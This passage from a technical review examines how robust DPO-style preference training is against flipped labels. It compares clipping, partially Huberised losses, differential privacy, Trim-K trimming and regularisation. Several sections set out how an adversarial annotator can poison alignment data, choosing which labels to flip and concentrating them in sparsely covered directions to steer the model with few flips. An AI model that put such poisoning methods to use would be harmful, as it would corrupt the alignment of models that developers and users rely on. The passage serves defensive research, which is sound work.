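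Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiments and could not reproduce the original figure at a flip rate of 45%. But at 20%, the ordinary and clipped losses did no better than chance, while Menon and colleagues' alternative classified every test example correctly. They also found that the original paper had misreported its thresholds. The stated cap of 1.0 would have had no effect, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1.

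That alternative, the partially Huberised loss, clips at a different point in the calculation. The logistic loss first turns the margin into a probability $p=\sigma(z)$ and then takes $-\log p$. The slope of the second step is $1/p$ in size, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Menon and colleagues cap only this slope, at a value $\tau$, and leave the first step alone. The push becomes

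$$\min\Bigl(\frac1p,\ \tau\Bigr)\,p\,(1-p).$$

When $p$ is above $1/\tau$, the partially Huberised loss gives the same push as DPO, $1-p$. Below $1/\tau$, the push is $\tau p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. The loss is therefore redescending, like Hölder-DPO.

| Margin | DPO | Clipped at 0.5 | Partially Huberised, $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
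| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

It also has the usual weakness of redescending losses on near-ties. At a margin of zero and $\tau=2$, a flip changes the gradient as much as under DPO, but the curvature is lower. If five labels are split three to two, the margin settles at 1.10, compared with 0.41 under DPO, so one flip moves it by 2.2 instead of 0.8.

The guarantee for the partially Huberised loss is also limited. Menon and colleagues prove that under random flips, the best classifier for clean data has a loss on the noisy data that exceeds the minimum by at most a bounded amount. They note that this gap can be zero only with a linear loss, and that deliberately uneven noise would require stronger assumptions.

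One of their experiments shows where clipping the full gradient could help. They mixed 10,000 ordinary points with 50 mislabelled ones about 200 times as far from the centre. The mislabelled points drove the best parameter to zero under both the logistic loss and its Huberised version, but barely changed it under the partially Huberised loss. Like Huber's estimator, the Huberised loss doesn't limit the effect of distance. A cap on the whole gradient would have limited each mislabelled point's gradient to the same maximum size as an ordinary point's. Clipping each comparison's gradient can therefore protect against unusually long feature differences, but not against directions that few comparisons cover.

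Results on images were mixed. When Menon and colleagues replaced labels at random with probability 60% on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 40.6% with the standard loss, 44.2% with batch clipping and 72.2% with the partially Huberised loss. On handwritten digits at the same noise rate, Mizrahi and colleagues reached 98.0% with the standard loss (the original paper reported 91.1%), 97.6% with the partially Huberised loss and 94.7% with clipping, so neither method helped on this dataset.

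### Clipping scores and adapting the threshold

Later methods put the cap elsewhere or vary it. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) limits the length of the vector of scores that a classifier assigns to the possible labels, which caps the loss. On CIFAR-10 with label errors that depended on the image, this raised accuracy from about 68% to 87%. If a developer applied the same idea to a comparison's margin, the label would stop influencing training once the margin passed the limit in either direction. Clipping would not affect near-ties, because their margins would never reach the limit.

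Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, recalculate the clipping threshold at every step. They fit two bell curves to the losses and treat the examples in the higher-loss curve as mislabelled. They set the threshold so that the average clipped gradient of these examples stays close to a chosen multiple of the average for the others. Over five kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, this gave an average accuracy of 74.0%, against 60.4% with a fixed threshold. The method relies on false labels having higher losses. When a preference model scores two options equally, a label and its reverse both have a loss of 0.69, so the method can't use the losses to tell which is false.

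Both papers test their methods on image classification, where an image typically has one correct label and many images share the same features. Preference data with only one label in some directions is a much harder case.

### Clipping with added noise

Differential privacy turns clipping into a guarantee about the trained model. In the standard version, a developer clips each example's gradient at $C$ and adds random noise in proportion to $C$ at every step, so that the noise obscures the contribution of any one record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\rho,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible trained models,

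$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\rho}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

The inequality is meant to stop outsiders from learning about individuals, but it also limits how much an individual can influence the model. For example, if $O$ contains every model that prefers a harmful answer to some prompt, the inequality limits how much one record can raise the probability of getting such a model.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of differential privacy for labels. It compares two examples with the same prompt and responses but opposite labels, so one flip counts as one change. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record, so a flip counts as two changes because it removes one record and adds another. The same paper shows that when $k$ records change,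 the factor $e^{\rho}$ in the bound becomes $e^{k\rho}$ and $\delta$ becomes $k\,e^{(k-1)\rho}\,\delta$.

The bound weakens quickly. Suppose a harmful outcome has a 1% chance when all labels are honest, each flip counts as one change, and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. The guarantee then allows that chance to rise to at most the following values.

| Labels flipped | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=1$ |
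|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 12% | no limit |
| 20 | 7.4% | no limit | no limit |
| 50 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Unlike clipping alone, this guarantee also holds in sparse directions, but only because the noise moves the parameter further there. As a simplified case, suppose the developer adds a single random vector to the summed gradient, with a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, and then trains until the pushes balance. In the 95-and-5 dataset, the noise typically moves the parameter by 0.08 in the first direction and 1.6 in the second. Flipping one label moves it half as far in each direction. This makes the effect of a false label hard to distinguish from the noise, along with the effect of an honest label that a selector chose for its information.

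Jiang and colleagues avoid some of this noise. Flipping a label changes a comparison's gradient only along $v$, so they randomise the gradient only in that direction. They randomly rescale the loss so that the gradient stays correct on average. This also avoids computing a separate gradient for every example, which takes over 100 gigabytes of memory for a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters this way.

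### Why selection needs its own accounting

The standard guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one record. Under active selection, a false label can also change which comparisons the algorithm selects next. If flipping an early label leads the selector to replace 20 later comparisons, the final datasets differ in 21 records. A guarantee that covers only labels no longer applies, because the texts differ too. A guarantee for whole records must cover at least 21 changes, which raises the factor from 1.1 to 8.2 at $\rho=0.1$.

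A developer can instead make the selection private by using clipping and noise to train every model that chooses queries. Jiang and colleagues prove that the privacy parameters add up when successive steps use the same example, even if later steps depend on earlier results. If each of ten rounds has $\rho=0.1$ and uses all the labels collected so far, a label from the first round has a total of $\rho=1$. The table then has no useful bound for an adversary who flips five such labels.

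Randomising each label before the selector or the model sees it simplifies the accounting. Randomised response keeps the annotator's label with probability $e^{\rho}/(1+e^{\rho})$ and reverses it otherwise. Anything calculated from the randomised label, including the choice of later comparisons, has the same guarantee, as long as nothing else uses the original label. At $\rho=1$, 27% of the labels are reversed, and the usual correction needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons, which could use up much of the saving from active selection. Still, *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) found that simple methods of randomising labels outperformed clipping with gradient noise on World Values Survey data.

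### Privacy and deliberate corruption together

Randomised response flips labels in the same random way that rDPO corrects for. *SquareχPO* (2025) makes this connection and notes that the random-flip model is weaker than the corruption model it studies, in which a share $\alpha$ of labels comes from an arbitrary distribution.

Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, give the sharpest results for that kind of corruption. If the corruption happens before the randomisation, the reward that the trained model loses is at most of order

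$$\kappa\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\alpha\right),\qquad c=\frac{e^{\rho}+1}{e^{\rho}-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and $\kappa$ is larger when the data cover the best model's responses poorly. Earlier work had $\sqrt\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$, so with 1% of labels corrupted, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If an adversary corrupts the labels after randomisation, the term becomes $c\alpha$, because the correction for the random flips amplifies the false labels too.

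Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, unless the number of false labels stays fixed. When that number is fixed, using active selection to collect fewer labels increases $\alpha$. Better coverage lowers $\kappa$, which counteracts the effect of a larger $\alpha$.

Weng and colleagues also extend the bounds to training that collects labels as it goes. But each label has the same chance of corruption in their model, so the adversary can't concentrate false labels in sparse directions. For this kind of training, they also assume that the adversary's choice in each round doesn't depend on the other samples. A dishonest annotator who reads the queries and decides when to lie violates both assumptions. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) allows an adversary to inspect the samples before corrupting a share of them, but only after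 the dataset is complete.

Weng and colleagues find that the unbiased correction isn't necessary when there is no deliberate corruption. Training on the probability of the reported label achieves a near-optimal rate if that probability accounts for random flips. The formula for this probability is the one used in flipping-aware DPO, with a constant flip rate.

### Trimming by possible impact

Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K for an adversary who can choose any $K$ labels in a finished dataset. It gives each comparison the score

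$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert,$$

which is how much a flip would change that comparison's gradient. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and trains ordinary DPO on the rest. A flip turns $v$ into $-v$, which has the same length, so the scores are the same before and after an attack. An adversary who can only flip labels can't influence which comparisons the developer removes. The method doesn't try to work out which labels are false, and the developer can calculate all the scores before training.

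Yang and colleagues compare the gradient of the attacked, trimmed dataset with that of plain DPO on the full, clean dataset. The difference has two parts. The clean bias is what trimming would change even if every label were honest. The surviving attack is the effect of flips on the comparisons that remain. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score among $N$ comparisons, then for any set of up to $K$ flips the length of the difference is at most

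$$\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

Suppose ten of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.5. With $K=10$, an attack on plain DPO can change the average gradient by up to 0.020. After trimming, the surviving attack can change it by at most 0.005, but the clean bias can be as large as 0.025.

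This total always exceeds the limit for plain DPO, because the clean bias already includes $\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}/N$, the most that $K$ flips can do to plain DPO. The formula therefore can't show that trimming is an improvement. Trimming helps when the actual clean bias is far below its limit, for example because the removed comparisons would have pushed the model in much the same direction as the others. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

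A second theorem covers the parameters. However long training lasts, the distance between the attacked, trimmed model and the clean one is at most the gradient bound divided by

$$\mu=\beta^2\,\underline{c}\;\lambda_{\min},$$

where $\underline{c}$ is the smallest value of $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ during training and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average $vv^\top$ over the comparisons that remain. The theorem assumes a log-linear policy, parameters that stay within a fixed distance of the reference, and remaining comparisons that cover every direction in which training moves. Without a minimum curvature, even a small constant error in the gradient can add the same displacement at every step, so the gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

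Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but gives the top $K$ less weight. The comparison ranked $r$ in the top $K$ gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, and the rest keep a weight of 1. The method approaches hard trimming when $\tau$ is small and plain DPO when it is large. In the largest experiment, $K$ was 48,000 and $\tau$ was 20,000, so the highest-scoring comparison kept 9% of its weight and the top $K$ together kept about 38%.

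### What a wrong budget costs

The developer has to guess $K$. If the guess is below the true number of flips, the guarantee doesn't apply. If it is above, trimming removes more honest comparisons than necessary.

To measure the second drawback, Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 clean comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, with $K$ set to 30% of the data. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a model trained with plain DPO on all the clean data, over 100 candidate responses to each test prompt. The divergence was 0.018 for hard trimming and 0.007 for soft trimming. For comparison, reversing 30% of the labels at random gave plain DPO a divergence of 0.041. With a small neural network in place of the log-linear policy, and fewer comparisons, the same error in $K$ gave divergences of 0.049 for hard trimming and 0.013 for soft trimming.

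They also held the attack at 20% of the labels and varied the developer's guess at that share from 0 to 32%. The adversary chose which labels to flip to steer the model towards a particular target. The next table gives the divergence from the clean model for hard trimming, with and without a penalty on distance from the reference. These tests used only two responses per prompt, so the values aren't comparable with those above.

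| Dataset | No penalty, $K=0$ | No penalty, $K=32\%$ | Penalty, $K=0$ | Penalty, $K=32\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Without a penalty, trimming made the model worse on all three datasets, even though a guess of 32% satisfies the theorem's requirement on $K$. Soft trimming also made it worse, but by less. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and trimming added a little more.

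Yang and colleagues also tried choosing $K$ by comparing each trained model with the clean one on separate data. For the versions without a penalty, this nearly always selected $K=0$. Across all versions, only 15 of 36 selected values were at least as high as the true 20%. A developer under attack has no clean model to compare with, so this test probably makes choosing $K$ look easier than it is.

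The scores are also less reliable when the developer trains more than the last layer, because feature differences then change during training. In the small neural network, recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced the divergence by 1 to 8%. Yang and colleagues give no guarantee for this case.

### Trimming the comparisons a selector chose

Trim-K ranks comparisons by the length of their feature differences and ignores how many other comparisons cover the same direction. The South African and caution comparisons have the same score, but reversing the label moves the margin by 0.05 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

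When length matters, trimming and selection work against each other. The widest-ellipsoid and D-optimal rules favour long feature differences, because $\sqrt{v^\top H^{-1}v}$ grows in proportion to the length of $v$ for a given direction, while Trim-K removes the longest ones first. If the five comparisons in the second direction have length 1.5 and the 95 in the first have length 1, Trim-K with $K=5$ removes all five. No label, false or honest, can then move the model in the second direction, and the developer has paid for five unused labels. The second theorem no longer applies, because the remaining comparisons don't cover that direction.

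With $K=3$, two of the five comparisons remain, and the adversary can still flip both. If they are near-ties and there is no penalty, flipping one moves its margin by about 2, compared with 0.8 before trimming.

Even in an existing dataset, the highest-scoring comparisons carried more information than average. On clean data, with a penalty and $K$ wrongly set to 30%, Yang and colleagues found that removing them increased the divergence by 0.009 more than removing the same number at random. A dataset built by active selection has fewer redundant comparisons, so trimming it would probably lose more information.

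## What happens when an adversary chooses which labels to flip?

Reversing one label in log-linear DPO adds the vector $\beta v$ to the summed gradient. When the flips are random, these vectors point in many directions and partly cancel. On average they still work against the preferences in the correct labels, which weakens the model's preferences but doesn't reverse them as long as most labels are correct. An adversary can choose comparisons whose vectors point the same way. A hundred unit vectors in unrelated directions typically sum to a length of about 10, whereas a hundred in the same direction sum to a length of 100.

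### How many flips an adversary needs

In their study of poisoning attacks, Yang and colleagues consider an adversary who wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Training ends where the total gradient is zero. If the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$ is $g^\dagger$, the flips must therefore add up to $-g^\dagger$. No single flip contributes more than $2\beta$, so the adversary needs at least

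$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. An adversary who is content to end up near the target can leave part of the gradient uncancelled, which lowers the bound.

The bound is much lower in directions with few labels. In the dataset with 95 labels in one direction and five in the other, each flip contributes exactly 1. To lower the model's probability for the majority's choice to 40%, the adversary needs only one flip when the five labels are split three to two, where $g^\dagger$ has length 1. When the 95 labels are split 48 to 47, $g^\dagger$ has length 10 and the adversary needs ten flips.

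Because $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all comparisons, an adversary needs only about a tenth as many flips to reach the same target on a dataset a tenth of the size with the same mix of comparisons. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip. But it also weakens the unflipped labels, so it mainly protects a developer who also uses a penalty.

The lower bound assumes that every flip points straight at the target, which the available comparisons may not allow. Yang and colleagues prove two further limits that depend on the dataset's geometry. One uses $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two feature differences. If $B$ is the length of the longest $\beta v$, then $K$ flips can't shift the gradient by more than

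$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}.$$

For 100 flips with $B=1$, the limit is 10 when $\mu=0$, 46 when $\mu=0.2$ and 100 when $\mu=1$. The value of $\mu$ depends on the most similar pair of comparisons in the whole dataset, so two near-duplicates can bring it close to 1. The limit is then no tighter than the one from counting flips.

The other limit is $\sqrt K\,\lVert V\rVert$, where $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the vectors $\beta v$. Its spectral norm $\lVert V\rVert$ measures how strongly these vectors concentrate along a single line. If 160,000 vectors of length 1 are spread evenly over 384 directions, 48,000 flips can shift the gradient by at most about 4,500, compared with 48,000 if all the vectors were parallel. An even spread gives the smallest possible spectral norm for vectors of a given length. The balanced datasets that D-optimal selection is designed to produce therefore limit how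 much an adversary's flips can add up, although a small dataset also takes fewer flips to steer.

If a target requires a larger shift than either limit allows, no choice of $K$ flips can reach it. Even a target within both limits may be out of reach.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an adversary who works as an annotator and wants to steer a separate reward model with as few label flips as possible. When the features are fixed, the labels affect the fitted model only through one sum per feature. With 384 features and 160,000 labels, a huge number of label patterns produce the same model, so the adversary can use the one that requires the fewest flips. Kusaka and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on this minimum number of flips and find that the attack saves the most flips when there are few features relative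 to comparisons.

The theory lets the adversary adjust each label's probability continuously, which is more realistic when many annotators label every comparison than when one does. A small, actively selected dataset has less of this redundancy, so an adversary has fewer easy substitutes for a given set of flips, but also fewer honest labels to overcome.

### The same methods under random and chosen flips

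The most direct evidence comes from the October 2026 paper in which Yang and colleagues introduced Trim-K. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, using 384 features from a small, frozen text encoder. They then reversed 30% of the labels in three ways:

- **Random:** chance picked the 48,000 comparisons.
- **Highest-impact:** the adversary reversed the comparisons with the longest feature differences.
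- **Targeted:** the adversary chose flips to steer training towards the mirror image of the clean result, equally far from the reference but in the opposite direction.

As in their trimming tests, the table shows divergence from a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts. Lower values are better.

| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
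|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Hard trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularized hard trimming | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Wasserstein-robust DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
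| KL-robust DPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

A divergence of 0.010 means that the model gives the clean model's typical responses, as a geometric average, about 99% of the probability the clean model gives them. At 0.289 the figure is 75%, and at 1.079 it is 34%.

The same number of false labels did seven times as much damage to plain DPO when the adversary chose which labels to flip as when the flips were random. In 35,256 of the comparisons (22%), the two responses had identical features, so flipping the label had no effect. Random flips often land on these comparisons, while an adversary who can see the features avoids them, which explains part of the gap.

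The divergence measures closeness to one particular model, not the quality of the responses, so a method that improved on the original labels would score badly. Yang and colleagues also gave the developer an unrealistic advantage by supplying rDPO with the true flip rate and the trimming methods with the true number of flips.

### Why rDPO and Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO

rDPO had a quarter of DPO's divergence under random flips but nearly four times DPO's divergence under targeted flips. Both results come from the same multiplier, which is 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%.

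When flips are random, the true labels lead by about 40 percentage points in every direction, and rDPO's multiplier of 2.5 restores the full 100. An adversary can prevent this by concentrating flips. If 60% of the labels in some direction are false, the true preference trails by 20 points, and rDPO multiplies that deficit too. The highest-impact attack is an extreme case that reverses every label among the longest 30% of comparisons and no others.

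The adversary's target was 40.3 from the clean parameters. Plain DPO ended up 30.7 from the clean parameters, while rDPO and Dr. DPO ended up between 54 and 58 away, farther than the adversary's target.

Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels to which the model already assigns high probability. Yang and colleagues point out that if the model fits false labels early in training, it assigns low probability to the correct labels that contradict them, so those labels lose weight. If 60 of 100 labels on a single comparison are false, plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.41 in favour of the worse response. With the setting Yang and colleagues used ($\beta'=1$), Dr. DPO has no finite stopping point, so the margin keeps growing until training ends.

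This explanation is incomplete. The same mechanism should exaggerate honest majorities, yet Dr. DPO stayed close to plain DPO when there were no flips.

The comparison left out label smoothing (cDPO) and the newer losses that discount surprising labels, such as Hölder-DPO and PLC-DPO. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the multiplier for label smoothing is 0.4, so cDPO would probably have moved less in the wrong direction than DPO under the targeted attack. It would also have learned less from clean labels.

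### Trimming the wrong comparisons

Hard trimming worked best against the highest-impact attack because the adversary and the developer ranked the comparisons the same way. Trimming therefore removed exactly the 48,000 comparisons with false labels. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing those comparisons, and trimming clean data produces the same divergence.

The targeted adversary also chose comparisons by direction, so only 42% of the ones it flipped were among the longest 30%. Trimming removed 20,232 false labels and 27,768 correct ones. Of the remaining 112,000 labels, 25% were still false, down from 30%.

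Trimming removed the longer false labels, which accounted for 59% of the attack's total length. Even so, the model ended up farther from the clean model than it did under plain DPO (0.335 versus 0.289). This is probably because the correctly labeled comparisons that trimming removed were also long, and long comparisons contribute the most curvature. Without them, the remaining false labels could move the parameters more easily.

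Adding a penalty on distance from the reference changed the result. Regularized trimming had a divergence 9% lower than regularized DPO under the targeted attack and 26% lower under the highest-impact attack. To check whether the ranking mattered, Yang and colleagues also removed the same number of comparisons at random, leaving out those with identical features. Random removal gave a higher divergence than trimming, by 0.009 under the targeted attack and 0.028 under the highest-impact attack. Under random flips its divergence was 0.004 lower, since length then doesn't indicate which labels are false.

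### Methods that stay close to the reference

Wasserstein-robust and KL-robust DPO minimise the worst average loss over all datasets close to the observed one. In the Wasserstein version, the close datasets are those produced by slightly moving the comparisons' features, and in the KL version, those produced by slightly changing the comparisons' weights. Both methods address differences between the preferences seen in training and those the model will encounter in use, and neither is designed to find false labels.

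Yet KL-robust and Wasserstein-robust DPO had the lowest divergences of any method under targeted flips, with only a small difference between the two. Their results also barely depended on the labels. Wasserstein-robust DPO had a divergence of 0.096 with no labels flipped and 0.103 when an adversary chose 30% of the labels to flip.

For a log-linear policy, moving a comparison's features changes its loss in proportion to the distance between the current parameters and the reference, so guarding against such moves amounts to penalising that distance. In the version Yang and colleagues ran, the penalty on a near-tie was 0.005 times the squared distance, compared with 0.0005 times in regularized DPO.

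KL-robust DPO gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss, the opposite of Dr. DPO. With the settings in this test, a loss 0.1 above the average raised a comparison's weight to 7.4, out of a maximum of 10. If training starts to favour one side of a disagreement, the labels on the other side quickly gain weight and counteract that shift. This probably also keeps the parameters near the reference.

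Staying near the reference as a defence also limits the influence of honest labels. The clean parameters were about 20.2 from the reference, half their distance from the mirror-image target. Under the targeted attack, regularized trimming ended up 21.2 from the clean parameters, so keeping the reference model and skipping DPO would have left the developer slightly closer to them.

The reference model in this test was also unusually good, because Yang and colleagues trained it separately on the same comparisons before any labels were flipped. A developer whose reference model already favours the wrong response needs labels that can shift the trained model away from that preference.

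### When the defence costs more than the attack

A 30% flip rate is a stress test, not an estimate of how many labels real adversaries control, so Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at lower rates, with 6,000 training comparisons from each of three datasets. This time they set all the reference's parameters to zero, so it contained no information about preferences. The divergences again compare only two responses per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as those in the previous table.

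| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Hard trimming | Regularized DPO | Regularized hard trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | 10% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| | 20% | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
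| | 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 10% | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| | 20% | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the regularized methods had at least twice the divergence of plain DPO, because the penalty distorted the model more than the attack did. At 10%, the two effects were about equal on Stanford Human Preferences, and DPO still had lower divergence on the other datasets. From 20% upwards, the regularized methods had lower divergence on every dataset. Trimming without a penalty never had a clear advantage, and adding trimming to the penalty changed the divergence by at most 0.004.

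Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on the share of false labels. If active selection lets a developer stop at 1,000 comparisons instead of 6,000, an adversary's 300 false labels make up 30% of the dataset instead of 5%.

The results at 5% may also understate the harm from small attacks. Yang and colleagues always aimed to reverse training completely, and at that rate the chosen flips left 67 to 70% of the required gradient shift unmatched. An adversary with so few flips would do better to pick a narrower target, such as the model's answers on one subject. A divergence averaged over all held-out prompts could easily miss that damage.

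These datasets also differed greatly from what an active selector would collect. Even the smaller ones had about 16 comparisons per feature, and the large one had 417. Nobody chose the comparisons for how informative they were, and the adversary acted only after the dataset was complete.

Most of the policies were log-linear, but Yang and colleagues also ran a targeted attack with 30% flips on a small neural network with eight hidden units and 32 features. The divergence was 0.213 for plain DPO and 0.297 for hard trimming. With a penalty, it was 0.141 without trimming and 0.115 with trimming. The four methods ranked in the same order as in the log-linear test, but a network this small is very different from a language model.

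### Chosen flips in a full language model

Tests of robust losses in full language models usually use random flips. Nishimori and colleagues, for example, gave rDPO the true error rate, which is useful only if errors are random.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, tested how deliberately chosen label flips affect a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They reversed up to 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the comparisons with the largest margins according to the reward model that produced the labels. They measured how often each trained model ranked clean test comparisons correctly.

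Every method became less accurate as the share of false labels rose. Under random flips, rDPO was the most accurate. When the flipped labels were those with the largest margins, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, and TPO was the most accurate at higher rates.

We would expect Dr. DPO's result from a loss that discounts surprising labels, because false labels on clear comparisons are surprising only while they are rare.

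TPO is itself a Wasserstein method, but it protects against changes in labels as well as in prompts and in the mix of user groups. For labels, it assumes that up to a share $\alpha$ of annotators could disagree with the reported preference on every comparison. The worst case has a simple form:

$$\ell(z)+\alpha\max(z,0).$$

This is one-sided label smoothing. Because $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$, the cDPO loss equals $\ell(z)+\varepsilon z$. TPO's label term is therefore the same as cDPO's when the model's ranking matches the label, and the same as plain DPO's when the ranking is reversed. Except at a tie, flipping a label changes the gradient by $(1-\alpha)\beta v$, so the reduction is half as large as under cDPO at the same rate.

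The change of slope at zero can keep a single flip from moving the margin of a near-tie with many labels. If 100 annotators label one comparison and $\alpha=0.05$, the margin is exactly zero for any split between 48 to 52 and 52 to 48, so one flip from an even split doesn't change it. A comparison with only one label isn't protected in this way. Without a penalty, its margin settles at 2.94, and reversing the label moves it to −2.94.

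The worst case that Jian and Yang analyse also allows the same share of error on every comparison. An adversary who fully reverses a few labels exceeds that share on each of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attack in their experiment. And that attack reversed the clearest preferences, which a selector looking for near-ties would rarely send to an annotator.

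## Can the limit be matched to the leverage that selection creates?

One flipped label moves the parameters of log-linear DPO by about $\beta C^{-1}v$. Smoothing, discounting and clipping mainly change the size of a label's gradient, and they leave the curvature $C$ unchanged or reduce it. But a selector creates leverage by leaving some directions with little curvature. A developer can respond by adding the same curvature to every direction, or by giving a comparison less weight when few others cover its direction.

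### A floor under the curvature

Quadratic regularization, the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$ from the earlier examples, gives the summed loss a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, however few comparisons the selector collected there. By the earlier bound for a loss with a minimum curvature, one flip can then move the trained parameters by at most

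$$\frac{\beta\lVert v\rVert}{\lambda}.$$

If no feature difference is longer than $\lVert v\rVert$, $K$ flips can move them at most $K$ times as far. This holds for any adversary and any selection rule.

When $n$ near-ties of length 1 share a direction and $\beta=1$, a flip moves the parameter by about $4/(n+4\lambda)$. The penalty therefore acts like $4\lambda$ extra labels in every direction, split evenly so that they favour no change from the reference model. These extra labels have little effect in a direction with 95 labels and a large effect in one with five.

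These imaginary labels also dilute the honest ones. For small margins, the parameter keeps a share $n/(n+4\lambda)$ of the value it would have without a penalty. The next table uses the earlier dataset, with 95 labels in one direction and five in the other. The reference model is indifferent, and 80% of the labels in each direction favour the same side. Each shift is the result of flipping one majority label.

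| Penalty $\lambda$ | Fitted probability, 95 labels | Shift, 95 labels | Fitted probability, 5 labels | Shift, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.06 | 80% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 79% | 0.06 | 66% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.04 | 56% | 0.16 |

At $\lambda=5$, the shift in the sparse direction and the parameter itself both fall to a sixth of their original size, with the parameter dropping from 1.39 to 0.24. As with label smoothing, an adversary still needs as many flips as before to reverse the preference.

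Like the ceiling under cDPO, the penalty protects the reference model's preferences, whether right or wrong. At $\lambda=5$, an isolated label can change the gap between the two log-probabilities by at most 0.2.

Yang and colleagues bound the same trade-off in their work on trimming. They compare the attacked, penalised model with one trained on clean labels without a penalty. Let $\Delta$ be their bound on the error in the average gradient, $\mu$ the minimum curvature without the penalty, and $R$ the greatest distance from the reference that training can reach. The two models then differ by at most

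$$\frac{\Delta+\lambda R}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

This bound is a weighted average of $R$ and $\Delta/\mu$, the bound without a penalty. A penalty therefore improves the bound only if $\Delta/\mu$ exceeds $R$, and even then can't bring it below $R$. The theorem supports using a penalty against severe attacks, but it doesn't show that the penalised model stays close to the one that honest labels would have produced.

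Developers usually average the loss over comparisons, so with a fixed penalty the cap depends on the size of the dataset. Yang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 on the average loss over 160,000 comparisons. This is equivalent to $\lambda=160$ on the summed loss, which adds as much curvature in each direction as 640 near-ties of length 1. With 1,000 selected comparisons, the same setting gives $\lambda=1$, and the cap on the effect of one flipped label is 160 times higher. A developer who uses active selection to collect fewer labels must raise the penalty on the average loss by the same factor that the dataset shrinks to keep the same cap.

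### A weight that depends on coverage

Di and colleagues keep the penalty small and instead give less weight to poorly covered comparisons. In their setting, contextual dueling bandits, a learner picks two responses to a prompt in each of $T$ rounds. A strong adversary, who sees each pair and its true label, can flip up to $K$ labels in total.

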